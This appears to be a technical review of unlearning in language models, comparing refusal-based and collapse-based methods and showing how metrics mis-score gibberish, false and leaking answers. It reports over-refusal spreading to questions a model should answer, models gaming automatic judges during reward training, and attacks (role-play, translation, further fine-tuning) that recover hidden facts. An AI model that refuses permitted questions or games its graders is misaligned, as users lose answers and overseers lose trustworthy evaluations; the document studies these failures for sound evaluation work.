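$$\min_\theta\ \sum_t \mathrm{JSD}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid q,s_{<t})\,\|\,\delta_{s_t}\big)+\lambda\sum_t\mathrm{JSD}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

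The distribution $\delta_{s_t}$ puts all the probability on the next token of the refusal. The second sum, over retained questions, keeps the model close to its original predictions.

The two losses produce gradients of very different sizes at the start of training. If the refusal token has probability $p$, the absolute values of the gradient on the logits sum to $2(1-p)$ with the ordinary loss and $p(1-p)\log\frac{1+p}{p}$ with JSD.

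| Probability of the refusal token | Ordinary loss | JSD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.00 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.007 |

The retain term has no gradient at first because the model hasn't yet changed. With the ordinary loss, the refusal term therefore changes the model sharply before the retain term can counteract it. With JSD, the refusal term's gradient starts small, so the retain term takes effect before the model has changed much.

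Singh and colleagues tested this on 100 little-known historical facts about events such as the Salem witch trials, using Llama 3.2 3B and their strict paraphrase test. The win rate compares the unlearned model's answers to general prompts with the original model's, and 0.5 means equal quality.

| Method | Facts still known | Retained accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 76% | 60% | 0.50 |
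| GradDiff | 2% | 47% | 0.22 |
| NPO | 6% | 45% | 0.27 |
| Refusal with a KL loss | 1% | 51% | 0.36 |
| JensUn | 0% | 56% | 0.48 |

JensUn did badly on the forgotten questions themselves, which general prompts don't test. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.2 3B unlearn four topics in succession. After JensUn, 77% of the model's answers to the forgotten questions were gibberish. One answer began with "No", the first word of "No idea", and continued into repeated text about the band No Doubt. The training target may be the cause, because JensUn repeats "No idea" until it is as long as the original answer and then cuts it off, so the model never learns to finish a refusal.

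The successor, JensUn++, trains the model to refuse with a complete sentence saying that it can't verify the information. To address the gap in the simple refusal loss, it places a random number of words from the true answer before the refusal during training, so the model learns to refuse even after it has started to reveal the fact. It also rescales the forget loss throughout training to balance it against the retain loss.

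| Method | Facts still known | Gibberish | All retained questions | Closest retained questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 95% | 0.4% | 53% | 44% |
| GradDiff | 38% | 84% | 47% | 17% |
| NPO | 29% | 25% | 43% | 24% |
| JensUn | 14% | 77% | 50% | 25% |
| JensUn++ | 3% | 0% | 52% | 39% |

A fact counts as known in this test if the model reveals it in answer to at least one direct, reversed or indirect question. After unlearning with JensUn++, unfamiliar attacks, including role-play and questions in French or Spanish, recovered no further facts.

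### Training on the model's own answers

Partial Model Collapse, the method of Scholten and colleagues, doesn't prescribe a response. It exploits a known problem: a model trained repeatedly on its own output loses variety until it produces only a narrow range of answers. The method causes this on purpose, for the forgotten questions only. In each round, the model writes $n$ answers to a question. A scoring rule $R$ favours answers that share few words with the model's original one, and the method picks an answer $\hat x$ with probability proportional to $e^{R(x)/\tau}$, where a lower $\tau$ favours the top scorers more strongly. The model then trains on that answer and on the retained data:

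$$\min_\theta\ -\log p_\theta(\hat x\mid q)+\lambda\,L(D_R)$$

Suppose 10% of the model's answers avoid the fact. In each round the model writes five answers, and the method picks one that avoids the fact if there is one. The chance that at least one of the five does is $1-0.9^5$, or 41%. If the model learns to match that rate exactly, the next round raises it to 93%, and after a third round almost every answer avoids the fact. Scholten and colleagues prove that, ignoring errors from sampling and imperfect training, the score converges to its maximum if the original model could produce a top-scoring answer at all.

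On the 10% split of TOFU, Partial Model Collapse balanced forgetting and retained answers better than GA, GradDiff and "I don't know" training on all three models tested. It also leaked less than "I don't know" training when the answer had to start with "The answer is:". In unrelated Wikipedia text, NPO lowered the probability of words from the forget set by 0.12 on average, while Partial Model Collapse had almost no average effect.

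The model's new answers are less predictable. They were false statements, gibberish or refusals such as "There is no public information", because the scoring rule rewards only difference from the original answer. A rule that penalised gibberish and made-up answers might steer the model towards refusals, but Scholten and colleagues leave that to future work. They stress that the method needs no correct answers from the deleted data, but the scoring rule compares each new answer with the model's original one, which usually states the fact.

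### Refusals that spread to other questions

A model that has learned to refuse some questions may refuse similar ones it should answer. Singh and colleagues checked 4,000 JensUn answers to retained questions on related subjects and found that 4.2% were refusals or broken text. The rate reached 9.0% for questions related to one topic. The questions paraphrased ones in the training retain set, so the rate could be higher for subjects the training data didn't cover.

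The results depend heavily on the retain data. Peleg and colleagues made Llama forget the 1986 Challenger disaster, then asked it about the shuttle Challenger, such as the year of its first flight. The original model answered 44% of these closest questions correctly. When the retain data covered neighbouring topics but not the shuttle, the model answered none of them correctly after either JensUn or JensUn++. For the results in the table above, the retain data included such close questions, along with unrelated ones that shared a word or sentence pattern with the forget set. With this data, JensUn++ lost only about five points.

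Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, found that refusal training without any retain data made a model refuse every question about knowledge it was meant to keep. With retain data, the model refused 1.2% of those questions.

### Whether a model that refuses has forgotten

Experiments by Chen and colleagues also help to separate refusing from forgetting. They used Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about pictures, and fictional people paired with photographs. Their method, FASD, combines an NPO-style loss on the words that state the fact with a refusal loss. The refusal loss trains the model to imitate a frozen copy of itself that has been told the information is unavailable and cannot predict the words to be forgotten. The researchers removed one part of the method at a time, then tested the model with four-option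 multiple-choice questions that gave it no way to refuse.

| Training | Correct when it can't refuse | Refusal quality (out of 5) | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both losses | 16% | 4.4 | 62% |
| Refusal only | 50% | 4.1 | 49% |
| Suppression only | 58% | 1.1 | 60% |
| Both, without blocking the forgotten words | 22% | 4.5 | 57% |

Guessing would score 25%, so the model trained only to refuse still knew many of the answers. Suppression alone did no better. It lowered the score on ordinary multiple-choice questions about the forgotten people from 62% to 53%, while the two losses together lowered it to 5%. This doesn't fit a simple account in which suppression removes knowledge and refusal hides it.

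A score below 25% could still help an attacker find the answer, if they learned to rule out the model's top choice. Chen and colleagues found that the best such strategy scored 30%, which they couldn't distinguish from chance. Forgetting was less complete on a separate test set, where the model still got 40% right, down from 61%.

Further training is a harder test, because it can remove a learned refusal without teaching the fact again. In separate tests, Singh and colleagues trained the unlearned models further on unrelated data and on the retain set. The refusal model with the KL loss had appeared to keep 1% of the facts it was meant to forget, but this rose to 40% after training on unrelated data and 51% after training on the retain set. The corresponding figures for JensUn were 3% and 23%, or 3% in both tests with twice as many unlearning steps. Storing JensUn's weights at lower precision,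 which can expose hidden knowledge, didn't bring the facts back.

Both models had been trained towards a refusal, and both looked almost perfect until the further training, so their first answers couldn't show which one had only hidden the facts. JensUn's resistance doesn't seem to depend on the damage that turned its answers into gibberish. When Peleg and colleagues removed four topics at once, JensUn++ gave proper refusals and still revealed the fewest facts after further training on the retain set. Training on the forgotten material itself recovered a little more. After Singh and colleagues retrained a JensUn model for 1,000 steps on two of its five forgotten topics, it answered 15% of the questions on the other three.

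## How evaluation metrics score collapsed, false and leaking answers

The simplest way to score unlearning is to compare the model's reply with the reference answer in the forget set, but this can mislead. In a constructed example, the question is which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in, and the reference answer is "Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience." That is 14 words if "Yun-Hwa" counts as two. The table gives the ROUGE-L recall of five replies, the word-overlap measure used in TOFU.

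| Reply | Matching words | ROUGE-L recall | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "always always always always" | 0 | 0 | Collapse |
| "I don't know." | 0 | 0 | Refusal |
| "She mainly writes in Mandarin." | 2 | 0.14 | False answer |
| "She mainly writes in English." | 3 | 0.21 | Leak |
| The reference with "Mandarin" in place of "English" | 13 | 0.93 | False answer |

Lower scores count as better forgetting, so endless repetition scores the same as a refusal and better than every other reply. Changing "English" to "Mandarin" lowers the score by only 0.07, because the fact is one word in 14. Rewording the sentence while keeping the fact lowers it by 0.79. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) note in *OpenUnlearning* that this problem is greater on TOFU, where the answers are long and follow templates, than on MUSE, where many answers are a single word.

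Real outputs show the same pattern. Li and colleagues scored one leaking answer and one collapsed answer from unlearned 1-billion-parameter models. They inverted the truth ratio so that a lower number means more forgetting in every column.

| Output | Probability | ROUGE-L | Inverted truth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning: the reference answer about Hsiao Yun-Hwa | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
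| After NPO: "She mainly writes in English." | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| After GA: "always", repeated, when asked about Takashi Nakamura's parents | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The gibberish gets a perfect result on all three measures. The leaking answer also looks forgotten on the first two, and its ROUGE score is below the 0.4 or so that retrained models get. Only the truth ratio gives some sign that the model still assigns the true answer a higher probability. Its inverted value of 0.34 means the false answers were, on average, about two-thirds as likely as the true paraphrase.

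### Scores based on probability

Answer probability has much the same weakness as ROUGE. Suppose a model now says "Mandarin" instead of "English" but keeps the rest of the sentence, giving "English" a probability of 0.001 and each of the other 13 words 0.98. With the truth ratio's correction for length, the reference answer still scores 0.60, although the model would name the right language only once in a thousand attempts.

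Perplexity on the reference answer is the inverse of that figure, or 1.7 here and about 17 for the leaking answer above. It carries the same information but has no upper limit. After a collapse it can reach the billions, which reflects broken predictions, not deeper forgetting. Researchers also use perplexity to measure fluency, but it can make collapsed text look fluent. Repeated text is easy to predict, so a model that writes "always" a hundred times may have a low perplexity on its own output.

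Two other scores give the model part of the reference answer and check what it predicts next. Exact memorisation is the share of words the model predicts correctly when given all the true words before each one. Extraction strength is the share of the answer still left when the model has been given just enough to complete it word for word. The model that says "Mandarin" gets 13 of 14 words right, so its exact memorisation is 0.93. It needs the first nine words, up to and including "English", before it can finish the sentence correctly, so its extraction strength is only 0.36. A model that now opens with "She" but completes the original sentence when given "Hsiao" has an extraction strength of 0.93, which shows that it still leaks the answer.

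The truth ratio and forget quality are calculated from the probabilities a model gives to prewritten answers, so they don't measure the text it generates. A collapsed model may give all of those answers almost no probability, but the ratio can still be calculated and can happen to resemble a retrained model's. However, forget quality falls when a model differs from the retrained one in either direction, so it can reveal too much unlearning as well as too little.

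Its p-value also depends on the number of questions. With the 40 questions in TOFU's 1% split, the two distributions of truth ratios can be about 0.30 apart at their widest point before the p-value drops below 0.05. With the 400 questions in the 10% split, they can be only about 0.10 apart. A passing score on the smallest split is therefore weak evidence that the distributions match.

### Testing the metrics on known models

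To test how well such scores detect knowledge, Dorna and colleagues fine-tuned 30 models that learned the facts about the forgotten authors and 30 that didn't. Some models in the first group learned the facts from paraphrases or biographies, and some in the second learned false answers to the same questions. The detection column below gives the chance that a model with the knowledge scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

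The last two columns come from about 400 unlearned models. The researchers stored the models' weights at lower precision, or trained the models on the forget set again, and checked whether the knowledge reappeared suspiciously fast. The best possible score in these columns is 1.

| Measure | Detection | Lower precision | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
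| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Answer probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |

ROUGE ranks about one in five pairs of models in the wrong order. The truth ratio is best at detecting knowledge after ordinary training but much less reliable after unlearning. A relearning score of 0.43 means the unlearned models regained the facts roughly more than twice as fast as a retrained model learned them. They still had this knowledge despite their good truth ratios. Extraction strength performed best overall.

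This comparison barely tests how metrics score collapsed models. All 60 models in the detection test came from ordinary fine-tuning, and for the other tests Dorna and colleagues excluded any model that had lost more than 20% of its utility. A metric that does well here could still give gibberish a perfect score, as extraction strength does.

### Multiple-choice accuracy and option E

On WMDP, accuracy close to 25% counts as successful forgetting, but a model that ignores the question and always picks A would score 25% if each letter is the right answer equally often.

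Gu and colleagues found a tendency of this kind using their fifth option, E. GA-type models chose E about as often when it was a sentence about the weather as when it was "I don't know". The table shows how often two models chose each of these answers when the options were in random order. Guessing would give 20%.

| Method | Chose "I don't know" | Chose the weather sentence |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 19.2% | 17.7% |
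| SimNPO | 20.8% | 19.9% |

Shuffling works as a control because a model that always picks E will choose "I don't know" only when that phrase is option E, which is one time in five. A model that picked the phrase for its meaning would choose it in any position.

A model that picks at random would also score 20%, so the shuffled result can't distinguish random choice from a fixed habit. The entropy of the model's first output token can help. For probabilities $p_k$, it is

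$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

If the model spreads its probability evenly over five options, $H$ is 1.61. If it puts 95% on E and splits the rest evenly, $H$ is 0.27. Gu and colleagues measured entropy over the whole vocabulary and found that it fell sharply after GA and NPO. The models gave very high scores to a few tokens, often rare or irrelevant ones, which points to a habit. But low entropy alone doesn't prove a fault, because entropy is also low when a model gives the right answer a high probability.

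The format of the prompt also affects scores. After representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) followed by "I don't know" training, one model chose the "I don't know" option 19% of the time, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points across small changes in format. Before unlearning, it chose that option 3% of the time, with a standard deviation of 1 point. A rate measured with a single prompt format could therefore be far too high or too low.

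### Combining memorisation, utility and fluency

A gibberish classifier can detect the repeated "always", which the other measures reward, but it rates fluency and not truth.

Dorna and colleagues build fluency into a combined score with three parts, using the harmonic mean (HM) throughout:

$$\text{Memorisation}=\mathrm{HM}(1-\text{ES},\;1-\text{EM},\;1-P_{\text{para}},\;1-\text{TR})$$

$$\text{Utility}=\mathrm{HM}(\text{model utility},\;\text{fluency})$$

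ES is extraction strength, EM is exact memorisation, $P_{\text{para}}$ is the probability of a paraphrased answer, and TR is a version of the truth ratio that rises with knowledge. A high memorisation score therefore means the model has forgotten more. Fluency is the classifier's rating of answers to the forgotten questions.

The third part, privacy, uses four membership-inference attacks, which try to work out from a model's predictions whether a text was in its training data. The score is high when the attacks give the same results on the unlearned model as on a retrained one. The table shows scores for a 1-billion-parameter model on the 10% split of TOFU. The last column is calculated from the rounded scores.

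| Model | Memorisation | Privacy | Utility | All three | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

GradDiff ranks last of the eight methods tested when the overall score includes privacy, but first when privacy is left out. The paper gives the retrained model 0.58 in both rankings, although that model's memorisation and utility scores work out to 0.47 without privacy. GradDiff's score without privacy is far above either figure, even though the method should produce a model that resembles the retrained one. The memorisation score keeps rising as the reference answers become less likely, even when they are already less likely than they would be for a model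 that never saw them.

The privacy score includes that penalty but requires a retrained model, which a developer won't normally have. For the same reason, Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings using only memorisation and utility, which probably made GradDiff forget more than a developer would want. Li and colleagues also leave privacy out of their combined score.

Fluency also has limited influence. If a model's utility on other questions is perfect, it needs a fluency of only 0.65 to match GradDiff's utility score of 0.79, with both measured relative to the original model. The combined score therefore falls sharply when the text collapses completely, but it can stay high when a fair amount of the text is broken. None of its components measures whether a fluent new answer about a forgotten author is true.

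### A best score with less coherent answers

*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* shows what happens when fluency isn't in the score. For each measure $m$, the paper calculates how far unlearning has moved the model from its original value towards the retrained model's:

$$\text{progress}=\frac{|m_{\text{unlearned}}-m_{\text{original}}|}{|m_{\text{retrained}}-m_{\text{original}}|}$$

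The progress score is capped at 1. Suppose ROUGE is 1.0 for the original model and 0.4 for the retrained one. An unlearned model with a ROUGE of 0.4 gets a progress score of 1, and so does a collapsed model with a ROUGE of 0. The forgetting score is the harmonic mean of several such progress scores, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility.

The paper also includes an audit of the answers themselves. The researchers added their contrastive term to SimNPO at several strengths in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, then generated answers to all 400 forgotten questions in TOFU's 10% split. Cleanness is the gibberish classifier's average probability that the text is clean. Repetition is the share of each answer taken up by its most frequent four-token sequence.

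| Strength of the term | Overall score | Cleanness | Repetition | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SimNPO alone) | 0.688 | 0.868 | 0.056 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.766 | 0.887 | 0.076 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.781 | 0.781 | 0.228 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.785 | 0.585 | 0.474 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 0.780 | 0.481 | 0.618 | 0 |

A developer who looked only at the overall score would pick a worse model. The best score came at a strength of 1.0, where a single repeated phrase made up almost half of a typical answer. Cutting the strength to 0.3 lowered the score by only 0.019, gave much cleaner text and made the facts harder to restore through further training.

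The two fluency measures don't agree completely. The classifier rated the text at 0.3 slightly cleaner than the text from SimNPO alone, but the text at 0.3 was also slightly more repetitive. The classifier still gave an average score of 0.585 to answers that were mostly repetition, so counting repeated phrases is a useful check on it.

No model refused any question at any setting. The audit checked for refusals by searching for set phrases, which could miss an unusual one, but finding none in 400 questions makes it clear that the models weren't admitting ignorance. Tests of general abilities, such as mathematics and following instructions, showed no significant change between strengths of 0 and 1.0. The broken text appeared only in answers to the forgotten questions, so a developer who tested only general abilities would have missed it.

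### Similar forget scores, very different answers

Benchmarks based on real people have the same difficulty. Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability in GRPO-based LLM Unlearning*, used reinforcement learning to make Qwen models forget ten people from RWKU, including Bruce Lee and Karl Marx. This is not gradient ascent, so the results bear on the benchmark and not on how GA behaves. The researchers compared four rewards:

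- The word-list reward went to any reply that contained none of a list of words connected with the person.
- The anti-refusal reward used the same list but also favoured replies that a classifier didn't label as refusals.
- The rubric reward went to replies that a language model judged useful on the broader topic and free of facts about the person.
- The refusal reward favoured replies that the classifier labelled as refusals.

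They then asked each model 60 new questions about the person it should have forgotten, and a different language model labelled the replies. The table shows the median over the ten people for a model with 3 billion parameters. A larger drop in the RWKU forget score means more forgetting.

| Reward | Change in RWKU forget score | Useful on the broader topic | Leaked facts | Refused or avoided the question |
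|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | −0.32 | 60% | 33% | 73% |
| Anti-refusal | −0.22 | 95% | 45% | 33% |
| Rubric | −0.22 | 98% | 2% | 83% |
| Refusal | −0.26 | 7% | 0% | 100% |

The anti-refusal and rubric models had almost the same RWKU forget score, but one leaked facts in 45% of its replies and the other in 2%. The refusal model scored only slightly better than either and was useless for nearly every question. The word-list model had the best forget score but still leaked facts in a third of its replies. Small differences between the forget scores mean little, because scores varied widely from person to person and the researchers trained only one model per person and reward. The differences in the replies are much too large to dismiss for those reasons.

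A reply could have several labels at once, so the rows add up to more than 100%. For example, a model asked about Bruce Lee's martial art might describe martial arts in general, which is helpful on the broader topic but also avoids the question. The 83% in the rubric row therefore doesn't mean that the model usually refused to answer.

### Three measurements that separate the failures

A developer can tell all of these failures apart with three measurements. The first is to label the model's own replies to the forgotten questions, including reworded and indirect versions, as leaks, false answers, refusals or collapsed text. The labels should also cover any written reasoning. The second is to apply the same labels to questions the model should still answer, especially ones close to the forgotten subject. The third is a multiple-choice test on the forgotten facts, with shuffled options and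 no way to refuse.

| What happened | Replies to forgotten questions | Shuffled multiple choice | Replies to retained questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | Meaningless | Any result | Correct or meaningless |
| Fabrication | False | Near chance | Correct |
| Residual knowledge | True, in whole or part | Usually above chance | Correct |
| Refusal that hides the fact | Refusal | Above chance | Correct |
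| Refusal after forgetting | Refusal | Near chance | Correct |
| Damage elsewhere | Any result | Any result | False, meaningless or refused |

If any of the three is left out, some of these rows become indistinguishable. For instance, the two kinds of refusal look identical without the multiple-choice test. Fabrication and honest forgetting can also look the same without the labels, since both can give accuracy near chance.

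The developer should run the same tests on the original model. Testing a retrained model, where one exists, shows how many of the false answers would have appeared anyway. Anyone who plans to release the weights also needs to test whether further training brings back facts that none of the three measurements detected, since people outside the company could do that training themselves.

One reply per question is not enough to rule out a leak. In many studies, including those by Li and colleagues and Balbastre and colleagues, the model always outputs the most probable next token. If a model has a 5% chance of leaking a fact in each sampled answer, testing it this way may never reveal the leak, but a user who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of seeing the fact.

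### Limits of model judges

Labelling thousands of replies by hand is slow, so most researchers use a language model. The labels depend on the criteria in the model's instructions. For example, an honest "I don't know" and an invented profession can both get top marks on the naturalness and similarity ratings that Li and colleagues used.

The rubric reward in the study by Balbastre and colleagues had a similar gap, since the rubric did not test accuracy separately. On a question about the martial arts style that Bruce Lee created, the judge gave full marks to a reply about martial arts in general. The reply avoided every fact about Lee, as the rubric required, but it included doubtful statements about films and broke off mid-sentence.

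Training a model against an automatic judge makes the judge's mistakes more common, because the model learns to produce whatever the judge accepts. One model trained with the anti-refusal reward answered a question about Marx with an apology and several sentences about its guidelines, which satisfied the classifier even though it was plainly a refusal. Another model, trained to refuse, answered a question about Marlon Brando's acting with "This method is transformative", which the classifier accepted as a refusal. Balbastre and colleagues found these cases partly because they used a different judge for the final evaluation.

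A judge also needs a reference answer to tell whether a reply leaks a fact or invents one. TOFU supplies a reference answer for each question about its fictitious authors, but a reply may add a book title or an award that the reference doesn't mention. For a private person, there may be no public record to compare with, so the judge may label a true detail as invented or accept a false one as harmless.

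Agreement between two judges is only limited evidence that their labels are correct, because both may have learned to misidentify refusals in the same way. A person still needs to check a sample of the replies, especially those that mix true and false details.
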